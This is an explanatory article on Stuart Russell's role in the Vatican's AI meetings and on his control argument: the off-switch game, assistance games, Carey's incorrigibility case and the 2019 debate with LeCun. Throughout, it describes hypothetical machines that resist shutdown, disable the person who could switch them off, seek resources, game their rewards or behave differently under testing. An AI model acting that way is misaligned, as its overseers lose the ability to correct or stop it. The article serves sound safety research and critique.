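# Stuart Russell and the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' meetings on artificial intelligence

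## What were the Vatican's AI meetings, and what part did Russell take in them?

The Pontifical Academy of Sciences, the Vatican's scientific academy of up to eighty researchers, has held workshops and conferences on artificial intelligence since 2016. People who discuss those meetings often mention Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who argues that humanity could lose control of machines more capable than itself.

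Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. In 2016 he founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which researches how to keep AI beneficial to people. *Stuart Russell*, a biographical page from the Bennett School at Cambridge, still lists him as the center's director. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) presented the argument about control to general readers.

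Russell's only Vatican talk on record took place on 30 October 2026, and the Pontifical Academy of Sciences did not convene it. Several Vatican bodies work on AI, and their names are easy to confuse.

### The academies and the doctrinal office

Pope Pius XI gave the Pontifical Academy of Sciences its present form in 1936. It succeeded a line of Roman academies that began in 1603 and once counted Galileo as a member. Members elect new academicians for their scientific work, and the pope then appoints them, most for life. Faith is not a condition of membership, and Werner Arber, the microbiologist and Nobel laureate who was president at the time of the academy's first AI workshop, is a Protestant. The economist Joachim von Braun has been president since June 2017. The chancellor is a churchman. Bishop Marcelo Sánchez Sorondo held the post during the meetings of 2016 and 2019, and Cardinal Peter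 Turkson holds it now.

The academy regularly invites outsiders to its workshops, so Russell would not have needed to be a member to take part. The academy has freedom of research, and a workshop statement has the authority of the people who sign it and is not Church teaching.

The Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences is a separate body, which John Paul II founded in 1994 for economists, sociologists, lawyers and political scientists. It organised the 2019 conference with the Academy of Sciences and has also run AI events without it. Arc's *Pope Leo's AI Moment* reports that the Academy of Social Sciences and Notre Dame Law School sponsored a two-day conference called "Digital Rerum Novarum", after the 1891 papal letter on labour and capital.

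The Pontifical Academy for Life is the academy that brought Russell to the Vatican. It also dates from the 1990s, but it is further from the natural sciences. Its field is bioethics, and its purpose includes promoting the Church's moral teaching on human life. In 2020 it launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles for companies and governments to sign. In May 2026 it held a conference on AI and human dignity with the consulting firm Deloitte (Rome Call, *Archbishop Pegoraro*, 2026).

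None of the three sets doctrine, which is the job of the pope and the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, a department of the Church's central administration. In January 2025, the dicastery and the department for culture and education issued a note on AI, *Antiqua et nova*. Pope Leo XIV followed in May 2026 with an encyclical, a formal teaching letter, called *Magnifica humanitas*. An invitation to speak at an academy is therefore weak evidence that the Church's teaching has taken up the speaker's ideas.

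### The meetings of 2016, 2018 and 2019

A scientist can be connected with one of these meetings by being invited, attending, giving a talk, signing a closing statement, or writing a chapter for the book that follows. These often go together, but none of them proves another, and the evidence about Russell differs for each.

The Pontifical Academy of Sciences held its first AI workshop, "Power and Limits of Artificial Intelligence", at the Casina Pio IV on 30 November and 1 December 2016. (The academy's later documents call it "Power and Limitations".) The workshop dealt with the mind as much as with machines. Harris (2016) covered it for a Catholic news agency in *Vatican weighs in on power, limits of artificial intelligence*. On the first day, Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind, gave a talk titled "Towards Artificial General Intelligence". On the second, the neuroscientist Stanislas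 Dehaene, a member of the academy, asked what consciousness is and whether machines could have it. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, also attended, and the physicist Stephen Hawking was among the scheduled speakers.

The question of control came up, at least outside the formal sessions. LeCun told Harris that robots taking over the world was a matter for philosophical discussion and not an immediate problem, since nobody had technology nearly powerful enough. Dehaene was more concerned, and called putting ethical controls into machines an extremely important goal that nobody had yet reached. Russell would have had plenty to say to both of them, which may be one reason people assume he attended.

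The published result was a short text, the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Final Statement of the Workshop* (2016). Russell is not among its twenty signatories (the list has twenty-one entries, but the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke appears twice). Roughly half the signatories work on the brain or cognition. Hassabis, LeCun and the roboticist Manuela Veloso are among the few whose main field is AI, and the list also includes the philosophers Patricia Churchland and Laurie Ann Paul.

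Russell did not sign the statement, but he could have taken part, because a participant can leave early or decline to sign. The missing signature is still some evidence that he did not take part, since the signatories include many outsiders as well as academicians, and a prominent AI researcher who had taken part would have been a natural person to ask. His absence from Harris's press report is very weak evidence, because the article names only six of the twenty signatories.

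A workshop on AI and democracy, dated March 2018, is harder to trace. *Science for Sustainability and Wellbeing in the Anthropocene*, the programme for the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' 2024 plenary meeting, lists the academy's earlier work on AI and related themes in a footnote. The list includes a working group on big data from November 2015, the 2016 workshop and the 2019 conference, but nothing from March 2018. It may be incomplete, or another Vatican body may have held the workshop. The workshop's organisers, speakers and any publications remain unclear, so it is not evidence of anything Russell did.

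The largest of the early meetings was "Robotics, AI, and Humanity: Science, Ethics, and Policy", on 16 and 17 May 2019, which the Academy of Sciences and the Academy of Social Sciences organised together. An announcement that FIAMC, a federation of Catholic doctors' associations, posted at the time sets out six groups of topics:

- the scientific foundations of AI and robotics
- relations between people and robots, and their effects on rich and poor countries, young and old
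- industrial uses, with their consequences for jobs, farming, health care and poverty
- interaction between robots and humans
- the changing character of warfare
- ethical and religious questions, robots' rights among them, and the need for regulation

Warfare has its own heading, but the control of machines that surpass people, Russell's central subject, does not. Russell has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack, so he would have been an obvious person to invite to at least the session on warfare. But the announcement names no speakers, and his work on the topic is not evidence that he was invited.

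In 2021 Springer published a book from the conference under the same title, edited by von Braun, Sánchez Sorondo, the sociologist Margaret Archer and the philosopher Gregory Reichberg. Russell wrote none of its chapters, but the introduction cites *Human Compatible*. This citation is the firmest link between Russell and the academy's early work on AI. *Human Compatible* came out in October 2019, five months after the conference, so the citation shows what the editors had read by the time they wrote the introduction, but not whether Russell spoke at the conference.

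There is no documented talk by Russell at the 2016, 2018 or 2019 meetings. It is unclear whether he attended any of them, but a participant list, a recording or a statement from him could settle the question.

### The 2024 plenary and the 2025 appeal

The academy returned to AI at its plenary of 23 to 25 September 2024, for which there is a programme. The meeting was mainly about the Anthropocene, the period in which human activity has reshaped the Earth, with AI as a second theme. On the first evening the French and German embassies to the Holy See, working with the academy, organised a panel on AI ethics and regulation. Its speakers included Hassabis, by then an academician, and Bernhard Schölkopf, a machine-learning researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. A session on the second day covered AI's opportunities and risks. Hassabis spoke there on using AI to speed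 up scientific discovery, the chemist Frances Arnold on the forces changing science, Virginia Dignum (listed as Maria Dignum) on social responsibility "beyond the AI hype", and the legal scholar Reinhard Merkel on brain-machine interfaces.

The programme does not list Russell as a speaker on that panel, in the scientific sessions or in the closing discussion of science policy. Because it gives names and times for each talk, this is much stronger evidence that he did not speak than his absence from a news report would be. A late addition is still possible, since one talk on the last afternoon is listed as "TITLE TBD", so the organisers were still filling in details when they produced the programme. But a late speaker would probably have left a written paper, because the Pontifical Academy of Sciences made one a condition of the invitation to speak.

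The next plenary on record met in September 2026. In his address to the academy's members on 24 September, *Membri della Pontificia Accademia delle Scienze*, Leo XIV (2026) gives the plenary's theme as the future of science in a changing world and thanks Turkson, von Braun and the academy's council for organising it. He greets the members and reflects on AI and climate change, but does not indicate who gave the scientific talks.

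An appeal, "Fraternity in the Age of AI", appeared in 2025, between the two plenaries. It was probably part of the World Meeting on Human Fraternity in Rome, where a group of AI experts met. *Il monito di Yoshua Bengio tra i padri dell'intelligenza artificiale*, on the Italian site Creatori di Futuro, reports that the journalist Riccardo Luna organised the experts' table and that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, took part. The promoters of the World Meeting were the Fratelli tutti foundation, St Peter's Basilica and the Vatican department for integral human development, and did not include the Academy of Sciences.

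It is unclear whether Russell signed the appeal. If he did, his signature would show that he supported its text and perhaps that he had some contact with people connected to the event, but it would not add to his record with the academy.

### The dialogue of 30 October 2026

Unlike the earlier meetings, the October 2026 meeting was described in writing by someone who attended. In *Report from the Vatican* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, describes a small private meeting. The speakers were the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, Russell, and Valérie Pisano, who has led Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Marcus then gave an improvised commentary, and afterward the group went to an audience with Leo XIV.

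The event's official title was "The Future of AI", and its subtitle called it a dialogue between the Vatican and scientists. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* names two organisers, the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation chaired by Tegmark that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, also tells the guests that the Academy for Life organised their meeting. Russell's invitation may well have come through the institute, since they had worked together before, notably on *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film against autonomous weapons.

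Zazoom's *IA dal Vaticano l'appello a regole e responsabilità umane* (2026), an Italian aggregator's summary of a Vatican News report, places the dialogue at the Casina Pio IV, the seat of the Academy of Sciences and the site of the 2016 workshop. Readers could easily credit the wrong academy and conclude from the venue that the Academy of Sciences had invited Russell. Other bodies can also use the building, and the audience that followed took place in the Consistory Hall of the Apostolic Palace.

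The audience may matter more than the venue, because members of the Inter-Dicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which brings together several Vatican departments, took part in the dialogue. Cardinal Michael Czerny spoke for the commission, and Zazoom reports that he called for a move from words and ideas to concrete action. Marcus endorsed many of Tegmark's recommendations for what "the commission" might put forward, which suggests that the speakers were, at least in part, advising this group on what to propose. If so, Russell was addressing people who help shape the Vatican's AI policy, which gave him more direct access than a scientific workshop would.

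Only fragments of what Russell told the participants survive. In the longest, from Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*, Russell says that the leading developers are trying to build superhuman machines and themselves concede that success would bring "a good chance that every human being will die". Russell wants them instead to build systems that are "guaranteed to remain under control and to further human interests". The article links to a news item from the Academy for Life alongside these remarks. The remarks read like a statement prepared for the press, so Russell may not have used the same words in the meeting.

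The other fragment is Marcus's second-hand account of what Russell said at the meeting. Marcus agreed with Russell "that the current path is untenable" and called this perhaps the most profound point of agreement. He went on to say that the sooner the industry recognises this the better, but it is hard to tell whether he was still reporting Russell's view or adding his own. Neither fragment gives Russell's reasons for thinking the path untenable or explains what a guarantee of control would consist of.

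## What is Russell's argument about control, and how does Human Compatible develop it?

Russell had explained his reasons long before the Vatican dialogue, above all in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019) announced the book on 8 October 2019, the day it went on sale. The center's later notices, *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK* (2020) and *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023), date the British paperback to 30 April 2020 and an updated British edition with a new afterword to 28 September 2023. Penguin Random House (2020) dates the American paperback to 17 November 2020. Russell was already making the main argument in talks in 2016 and made much the same one at Oxford in 2025, so his shorter essays and technical papers help fill in the steps.

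### Why a wrong objective is dangerous

AI researchers have mostly counted a machine as intelligent if its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls this the standard model, in which people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. A route planner minimises a quantity such as travel time. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, maximises a score called a reward.

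People can't write down everything they care about, so any objective they give a machine will leave something out. Russell's usual example is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. His wish was granted exactly, so his food turned to gold too. The same problem occurs on a small scale in software. If a designer rewards a cleaning robot for each bit of dirt it picks up, the robot's best strategy is to dump the dirt out and pick it up again.

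Russell also gives the example of social media, where an algorithm that maximises clicks can learn what people like, but can also change people so that their clicks become easier to predict. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* cites a magazine article that Russell co-wrote as its source for this, so the example works better as an illustration than as evidence.

A more capable machine is an improvement if its objective is good, but it is worse than a weak machine if its objective is bad, because it finds more ways to raise its score by harming whatever the objective left out. A cleaning robot that exploits flaws in its reward is a nuisance, but a system that could run a power grid or a laboratory might do permanent damage in the same way.

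Such a machine has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off first, so a sufficiently capable one will take steps to keep running. It also has a reason to acquire money and computing power, because they help with almost any objective. This behavior requires only a competent machine and a badly specified objective. It doesn't require an instinct for survival, and Russell sees "no need to posit some form of emergent consciousness" or any malice.

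Russell concludes that the standard model makes loss of control "almost inevitable", which is stronger than his argument supports. The argument shows that such a machine would have an incentive to resist being switched off. Whether it acts on that incentive depends on how far ahead it plans, what it knows about its off switch and whether it is able to resist. The argument is much more convincing for very capable machines, which are the ones Russell has in mind.

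### The three principles and where they came from

*Human Compatible* proposes to drop the fixed objective. Russell gives three principles for building machines:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the start it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its information about them comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

"Preferences" here covers what a person would choose among whole possible futures, all things considered, and not just what they would pick from a menu. "Behaviour" includes commands, requests, permissions and even failures to act. An instruction is therefore evidence of what someone wants, and the machine need not treat it as final. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, quotes Russell on what a good robot would have asked Midas: "Are you sure? Including your food, drink, and relatives?"

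The principles predate the book. In his 2016 slides, *AI: The Story So Far*, Russell lists almost the same three, but he writes "values" instead of "preferences" and calls behaviour the "best" source of information rather than the "ultimate" one. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, introduced the mathematical model behind both versions. He now calls such models assistance games.

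An assistance game has two players, a person and a machine, who receive the same reward, which depends on what the person values. The person knows those values, while the machine starts with only a prior, a set of probabilities over what they might be. At each step both players observe the situation and act, and the machine updates its probabilities based on what the person did. The machine learns the person's tastes without adopting them. A household robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for them, but shouldn't want any itself.

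In earlier methods, a machine learned by watching a person who acted as if unobserved. In an assistance game, the person can do better by teaching the machine. In one of the paper's examples, the two players make paperclips and staples. The person can make two items, and the machine can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A person who values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51 would, if working alone, make two staples, worth 1.02. But a machine that saw this would probably then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, they signal that they value both almost equally, and the machine's best response is to make 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains about 4 on the machine's.

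Such games are hard to solve, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the machine can act optimally by tracking only the current situation and its current beliefs about the person, without a full history. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation further and relaxes the assumption that the person is rational.

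### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), by the same four authors, applies the idea to shutdown. In its model, a machine has one possible action, worth U to the person. U may be negative, and the machine isn't given its value. The machine can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

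*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through a numerical example from *Human Compatible*. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Given Rob's information, the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to +60.

- Booking at once is worth the midpoint of the range, +10.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Asking Alice is worth +18. There is a 60% chance that the booking is good for her, with an average value of +30, and she says yes. Otherwise she says no and gets 0. So the total is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

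The expected value of asking is 8 higher than that of booking because Alice can veto a bad booking, which has a 40% chance of occurring and would do an average harm of 20.

The general result is

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over everything the machine considers possible. The left side is the value of waiting for a person who always decides correctly, because that person gets U when U is positive and 0 when it isn't. The right side is the best the machine can do alone. The proof is short. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0.

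Waiting is strictly better if the machine is uncertain whether U is positive or negative, but it has no advantage once the machine is certain. If the machine is certain that U is +50, for example, acting at once and waiting are both worth 50. It then has no reason either to disable its switch or to keep it, and even the slightest doubt about the person's judgement can give it a reason to disable the switch.

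The result also depends on the person having a reason for pressing the switch. If a coin toss decided whether Rob could book the hotel, waiting would be worth 5, half of the 10 from booking at once, so Rob would do better to disable the switch.

In Russell's phrase "provably beneficial AI", "provably" refers to theorems about a model, which hold if the model's assumptions hold. His 2020 slides, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, make a bolder claim, putting the line "Theorem: Robot is provably beneficial" under a cartoon version of the off-switch reasoning. *If We Succeed* more carefully states that a machine that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to people, under certain assumptions about the machine's prior. This result is about averages, so it allows for some bad outcomes. It also does not establish that any actual software is solving an assistance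 game.

### People who make mistakes

Unlike Alice, real people don't always know what is good for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the toddler an off switch. They found that whether the machine lets a person switch it off depends on the balance between its own uncertainty and the person's unreliability.

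In Neth's simpler version, the person gives the wrong answer with some fixed probability. He calculates the result for a machine that is 90% confident, and the other rows use the same arithmetic.

| Possible values of the action | Act at once | Ask a person who never errs | Error rate above which asking is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 | about 31% |
| −10 to +90 | 40 | 40.5 | about 1.2% |
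| 0 to +100 | 50 | 50 | 0% |

An uncertain machine will tolerate a lot more human error than a confident one, which will tolerate hardly any. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that a machine with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from, so designers can't just make their machines as uncertain as possible. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) used a more realistic model of a person, who can't always tell similar options apart, and confirmed that uncertainty is necessary. The table shows that it is not sufficient.

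Russell's approach was appealing because designers wouldn't have to write down the right objective. Neth's most damaging point is that if people sometimes give misleading answers, whether the machine defers depends on its prior beliefs about what they want, and these are presumably as hard to get right as the objective.

Russell accepts that people are irrational and argues that machines must therefore learn how people actually think. A machine that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that someone who lost a chess game had wanted to lose, rather than that they had made a mistake. His proposal is more a research programme than a solution, and it has a known obstacle. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that nothing can be inferred about a person's objectives from their behaviour without some assumption about the kind of mistakes they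 make. Someone has to supply that assumption, and it may be wrong.

### Machines with a faulty model

A machine's uncertainty can also cover the wrong possibilities. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines a choice between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, in which case the machine counts the −50 as +54.

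The faulty machine will take the risky action whatever anyone tells it. It is uncertain which kind of person it is dealing with, as Russell recommends, but it rates the risky action above the safe one for either kind. In 5% of cases the result is a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The game never yields more than 2, so no human strategy can make up for that loss. An ordinary shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey it. A hard-coded shutdown raises the expected result to 0.9, unless the machine finds a way around it.

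The strongest objection to the off-switch result as a safety measure is that the theorem assumes the machine's model of human preferences is sound, while people want an off switch mainly for cases where something else has gone wrong. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. He thinks it could be combined with an assistance game.

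A related worry is that once the machine has worked out what people want, or believes it has, it has no further reason to defer to them. An online review, *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, credits Russell with a partial answer, which is to ensure that the machine considers the true preferences among other possibilities and can add features it had overlooked. The off-switch paper's answer is that even a machine that knew someone's preferences perfectly could still gain by asking, since the person might know some fact about the world that it lacked. Neither answer helps with a machine that is confident but mistaken about what people want.

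### People who see less than the machine

In the original game the person knows everything that matters, but a very capable machine would probably know a great deal that its users don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Russell co-wrote, addresses this problem and proves that a machine may do best by bypassing a perfectly rational person, even if both want exactly the same thing.

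Their example is an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, which only the user knows. The code is of a legacy or a modern type, which only the assistant knows. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

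Suppose the assistant always asks. A user on version 1.0 should refuse, since the average there is −1, and a user on version 2.0 should agree, since the average is +2. Always asking is therefore worth an average of 1 over the four cases. The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4, or 1.75.

A machine can always defer to a person who knows everything it knows. When the person lacks some of the machine's information, giving the person more information, giving the machine less, or letting the two communicate through a limited channel can make the machine defer less often, even though these seem like obvious ways to make it defer more.

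In this example the user is better off when the assistant acts alone. But the example separates two aims that the original game had joined, serving people's preferences and letting people stop the machine at any time. Russell's first principle requires only the former. Someone who wants human control for its own sake, or as insurance against errors like Carey's, would need to add it separately.

Neth sees a general dilemma in such cases. Strong assumptions make it possible to prove that a machine will defer, but real machines may not satisfy those assumptions. Weaker assumptions would cover more machines, but much less could be proved from them. He leaves open whether something in between exists.

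### Where the programme stands

Russell's most recent detailed account is a talk he gave at Oxford on 27 February 2025. Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports him as arguing that assistance games make it possible to derive guarantees that "might someday underpin" provably beneficial AI. This claim is much more modest than the "Theorem" in the 2020 slides. Russell also raised questions the theory hasn't settled, such as whose preferences should count and what to do about preferences that other people have manipulated.

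Some of the difficulties Russell admits are not mathematical. In *If We Succeed* he is pessimistic about enforcement, because a criminal could deploy an unsafe system even if safe designs existed, and the world has not managed to stop ordinary malware. He also worries that people might hand so much work to safe machines that they lose the ability to run their own civilisation.

Developers do not build the leading AI systems as assistance games. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to the decision rules that the theorems assume. The closest common practice is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to score well on a prediction of those judgements. This fits Russell's third principle, since the information about human preferences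 comes from human behaviour. But the training pushes the model towards a high score on a learned measure, which looks more like the standard model.

The mismatch weakens Russell's original argument as well as his remedy. He warns about machines that pursue an objective people have written down, but it isn't clear that a language model pursues any single objective when someone uses it. His complaint at Oxford about "a giant black box whose internal operations are mysterious" fits these systems better. People can't prove that a system is pursuing the right thing if they can't tell what it is pursuing.

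In 2022 Russell thought it likely that within a decade AI would move back from pure deep learning towards modular systems with well-defined parts, which would be easier to reason about. So far that has not happened, and in his remarks for the Vatican dialogue of October 2026 he was still urging developers to build systems with a guarantee of control.

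## Where do the academy's and the popes' texts agree with Russell, and where do they differ?

The Vatican's texts come closest to Russell on autonomous weapons and, since October 2026, on the danger of building systems that nobody can control. They differ from him most on what machines should serve, since Russell argues for people's preferences and Catholic thought appeals to human dignity and the common good. The only known citation of Russell in these texts is in the 2021 conference book, so similarities elsewhere are not evidence that anyone borrowed from him.

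### The 2016 statement

The 2016 workshop ended with a statement that there was no evidence that a "run-away intelligence with a will of its own" was about to emerge. That was a reasonable forecast at the time, but it doesn't answer Russell, because his argument doesn't depend on advanced AI having a will of its own or arriving soon.

Russell had made the point about the will in print about a month earlier. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) wrote that the risk "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness". They argued that it comes from deploying an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who set its objectives, because the results are unpredictable and may be irreversible.

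In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a June 2016 magazine piece, Russell recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The story shows only that experts can be badly wrong about when a technology will arrive. But if a reliable way to control AI takes decades to develop, people need to start work on it long before they see a runaway machine.

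Another sentence in the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' statement is much closer to Russell's view. It recommends special attention to the "value functions that AI is asked to optimize", since they may have "unexpected biases or inhuman consequences". "Value functions" here clearly means machines' objectives, so the sentence describes the Midas problem in general form.

The statement doesn't take the point any further. Its list of dangers includes lost jobs, inequality, a costly arms race, unknown effects on children's brains and a loss of motivation, but not loss of control. Its main remedy is that AI software might have to pass ethical and safety tests before release, much as vehicles go through crash tests. The examples it gives are social impact and racial prejudice. Such tests could catch a biased hiring program, but they are less reassuring for the machines Russell worries about. A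 machine with a reason to avoid shutdown also has a reason to pass its tests, so unlike a car, it may behave differently when it is being tested.

### Russell's argument with Yann LeCun

LeCun, who signed the 2016 statement, argued with Russell in public in 2019 about whether machines would resist shutdown. The argument began on 26 September, when LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. In their view, AI has no survival instinct because it never went through natural selection, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They were more worried about new weapons and lost jobs.

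Russell and several other researchers replied on Facebook, in a thread that *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. The Next Web (2019) covered the thread on 10 October, two days after *Human Compatible* went on sale.

Russell turned his coffee example into a small Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions step by step to maximise its reward. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person may switch it off first, but the agent has a button that switches off the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a switch-off is p. Leaving the person alone is then worth 1 − p on average, and pressing the button is worth 1. Pressing is better however small p is, even for an agent with no hatred or desire for power.

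Zador objected that in the real world attacking people is risky, since they may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. By the same arithmetic, if pressing the button carries a risk q of losing the coffee, pressing it is worth 1 − q, which is better than not pressing it only when q is smaller than p. So Zador was right that the result doesn't cover every machine, but q will probably fall as machines become more capable. He also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch and leave people unharmed. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

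LeCun gave five reasons for not worrying:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to protect itself, and people can turn it off.
- Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He compared it to building cars without brakes.
- Designers would keep some way of adding new terms to the objective when unforeseen problems appeared.
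- Even a superintelligent machine is physically vulnerable. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
- A second machine built only to neutralise the first would win, given similar computing power.

Much depends on whether designers could keep changing the objective. A machine with a fixed objective has the same reason to resist a change to it as to resist shutdown, because a coffee robot given a new objective will fetch less coffee. LeCun answered that people can modify a machine's firmware directly, which they can't do to each other. But Russell is worried about machines that can stop people from modifying them.

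LeCun and Russell both used Facebook as evidence. LeCun said that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion, which he saw as the normal way of fixing mistakes. Russell replied that competent people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of users, and were lucky that they could reset it. The example supports Russell's view that designers easily get objectives wrong, but it also supports LeCun's view that they can correct such mistakes, at least when the system doesn't resist.

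LeCun also pointed out that almost no AI system of the time was autonomous. Developers trained systems in advance, and the systems then did their tasks without regard to the objective. That was a fair reply in 2019, but it gets weaker as systems plan and act more on their own.

Yoshua Bengio, trying to summarise the debate, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when humanity's existence was at stake. LeCun himself thought that objectives must be changeable because nobody can predict all their effects. He thought he and Russell disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system whose objective nobody could change. This is consistent with the statement he signed in 2016, since he could warn about badly chosen value functions and still deny that they threatened humanity.

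### The 2021 book

The introduction to the academy's conference book cites *Human Compatible* once, where it says that the contributors disagree about whether robots could be conscious or count as persons. The citation is oddly placed, because Russell's argument about control doesn't depend on either question. The introduction also praises a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener as an early work on the ethics of technology. Dafoe and Russell credit Wiener with stating the control problem clearly in 1960, almost certainly in the same article. The editors therefore knew of Russell's book and its most important forerunner, but didn't use either to discuss control.

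The editors also reused much of the 2016 statement. They kept the phrase about unexpected biases and inhuman consequences but applied it to AI in general, added social division and racial and gender bias as examples, and dropped the mention of value functions. The passage closest to Russell is about nuclear weapons. In it, the editors warn that purely logical reasoning from the wrong values could be disastrous if a machine decided whether to launch.

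Sánchez Sorondo's chapter starts from Aristotle's and Thomas Aquinas's distinction between a principal cause, which acts by its own power, and an instrument, which acts only when something else moves it. An axe cuts because it is sharp, but it makes a bed only because a carpenter guides it. He argues that robots are instruments. They may do their work better than people can, but they can't choose a purpose other than the one programmed into them.

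Russell could accept nearly all of this. In the standard model, too, people supply the purpose and the machine treats it as fixed. He thinks this is dangerous because the machine will keep pursuing that purpose after people realise it was the wrong one. The coffee robot that disables a person is still pursuing its original purpose, but by a new means. A carpenter decides what an axe is for and guides every stroke, whereas a capable machine works out for itself how to achieve the purpose it is given.

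The chapter is closer to Russell where it quotes *Laudato si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment, on how hard it has become to use technology without being dominated by its internal logic. In that passage, a whole society loses control without any single machine taking it. Russell made a similar point when he told LeCun that fossil-fuel companies maximise a fixed objective, profit, and had outwitted the rest of humanity over climate change, although nobody had designed them as a threat.

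The 2016 statement said that passing safety tests "could" become a condition for releasing AI software, and the book says it "should". The book also proposes that independent design teams duplicate safety checks, and that developers should ideally have a legal duty to make robots trustworthy and controllable. It only suggests considering the outside civil boards that the statement called for. The editors envisage long negotiations over international rules, like those on trade, perhaps under the United Nations.

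A legal duty to make machines controllable is close to what Russell wants. To show that a developer has met the duty, the book relies on tests, checks and outside review, while Russell wants a design from which people can prove that control will hold.

### Preferences, dignity and the common good

Sánchez Sorondo and Russell agree that machines should serve people and have no ends of their own. For Russell, a machine serves people well if it brings about the futures they would choose. Catholic thought holds that some things are good for people whether or not they choose them, and that everyone has a dignity that doesn't depend on anybody's wishes. It defines the common good as the social conditions in which everyone can flourish, which is more than the sum of what individuals want.

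The Vatican's January 2025 doctrinal note, *Antiqua et Nova*, objects to defining intelligence by results alone. AI researchers call a system intelligent if it produces the right responses, however it produces them. Human intelligence, according to the note, belongs to the whole person, including the body and relationships with others, and is directed towards truth and goodness. AI cannot currently replicate moral discernment.

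Russell's standard model uses the kind of definition of intelligence that the note calls reductive. This criticism weakens his warning only a little, since a machine that is very good at achieving objectives is dangerous whether or not it thinks as people do. It is a bigger problem for his remedy, because if understanding what is good for someone takes moral discernment, a machine could study that person's behaviour, predict every choice correctly and still be wrong about what is good for them.

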